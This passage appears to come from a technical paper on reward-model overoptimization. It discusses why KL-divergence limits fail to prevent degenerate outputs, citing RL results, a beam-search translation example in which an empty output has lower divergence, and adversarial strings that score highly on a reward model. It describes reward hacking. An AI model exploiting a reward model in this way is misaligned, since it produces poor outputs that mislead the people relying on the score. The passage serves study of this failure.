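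The usual safeguard against overoptimizing a reward model is to limit the KL divergence from the original model. Aouad and colleagues derive that this limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, penalizing KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

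A limit on KL divergence from the model would have the opposite effect in beam search. If a system always returns the same output $y$ for a sentence, its KL divergence from the model is exactly $-\log P(y \mid x)$, so the most probable output has the smallest divergence. For the headline about the Thai bombing, the divergence is 9.60 if the system always returns the good 12-token translation and 7.91 if it always returns nothing, so a limit of 8 would permit the empty output and forbid the translation.

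With a reward model, the worst outputs can be much further from what the language model would normally produce. When Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that one reward model scored highly, the best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model, so even a loose KL limit would rule out a system that always returned it. A KL limit can keep a system away from text that its model would almost never produce, but it doesn't protect against a bad output that is also the model's most probable one.
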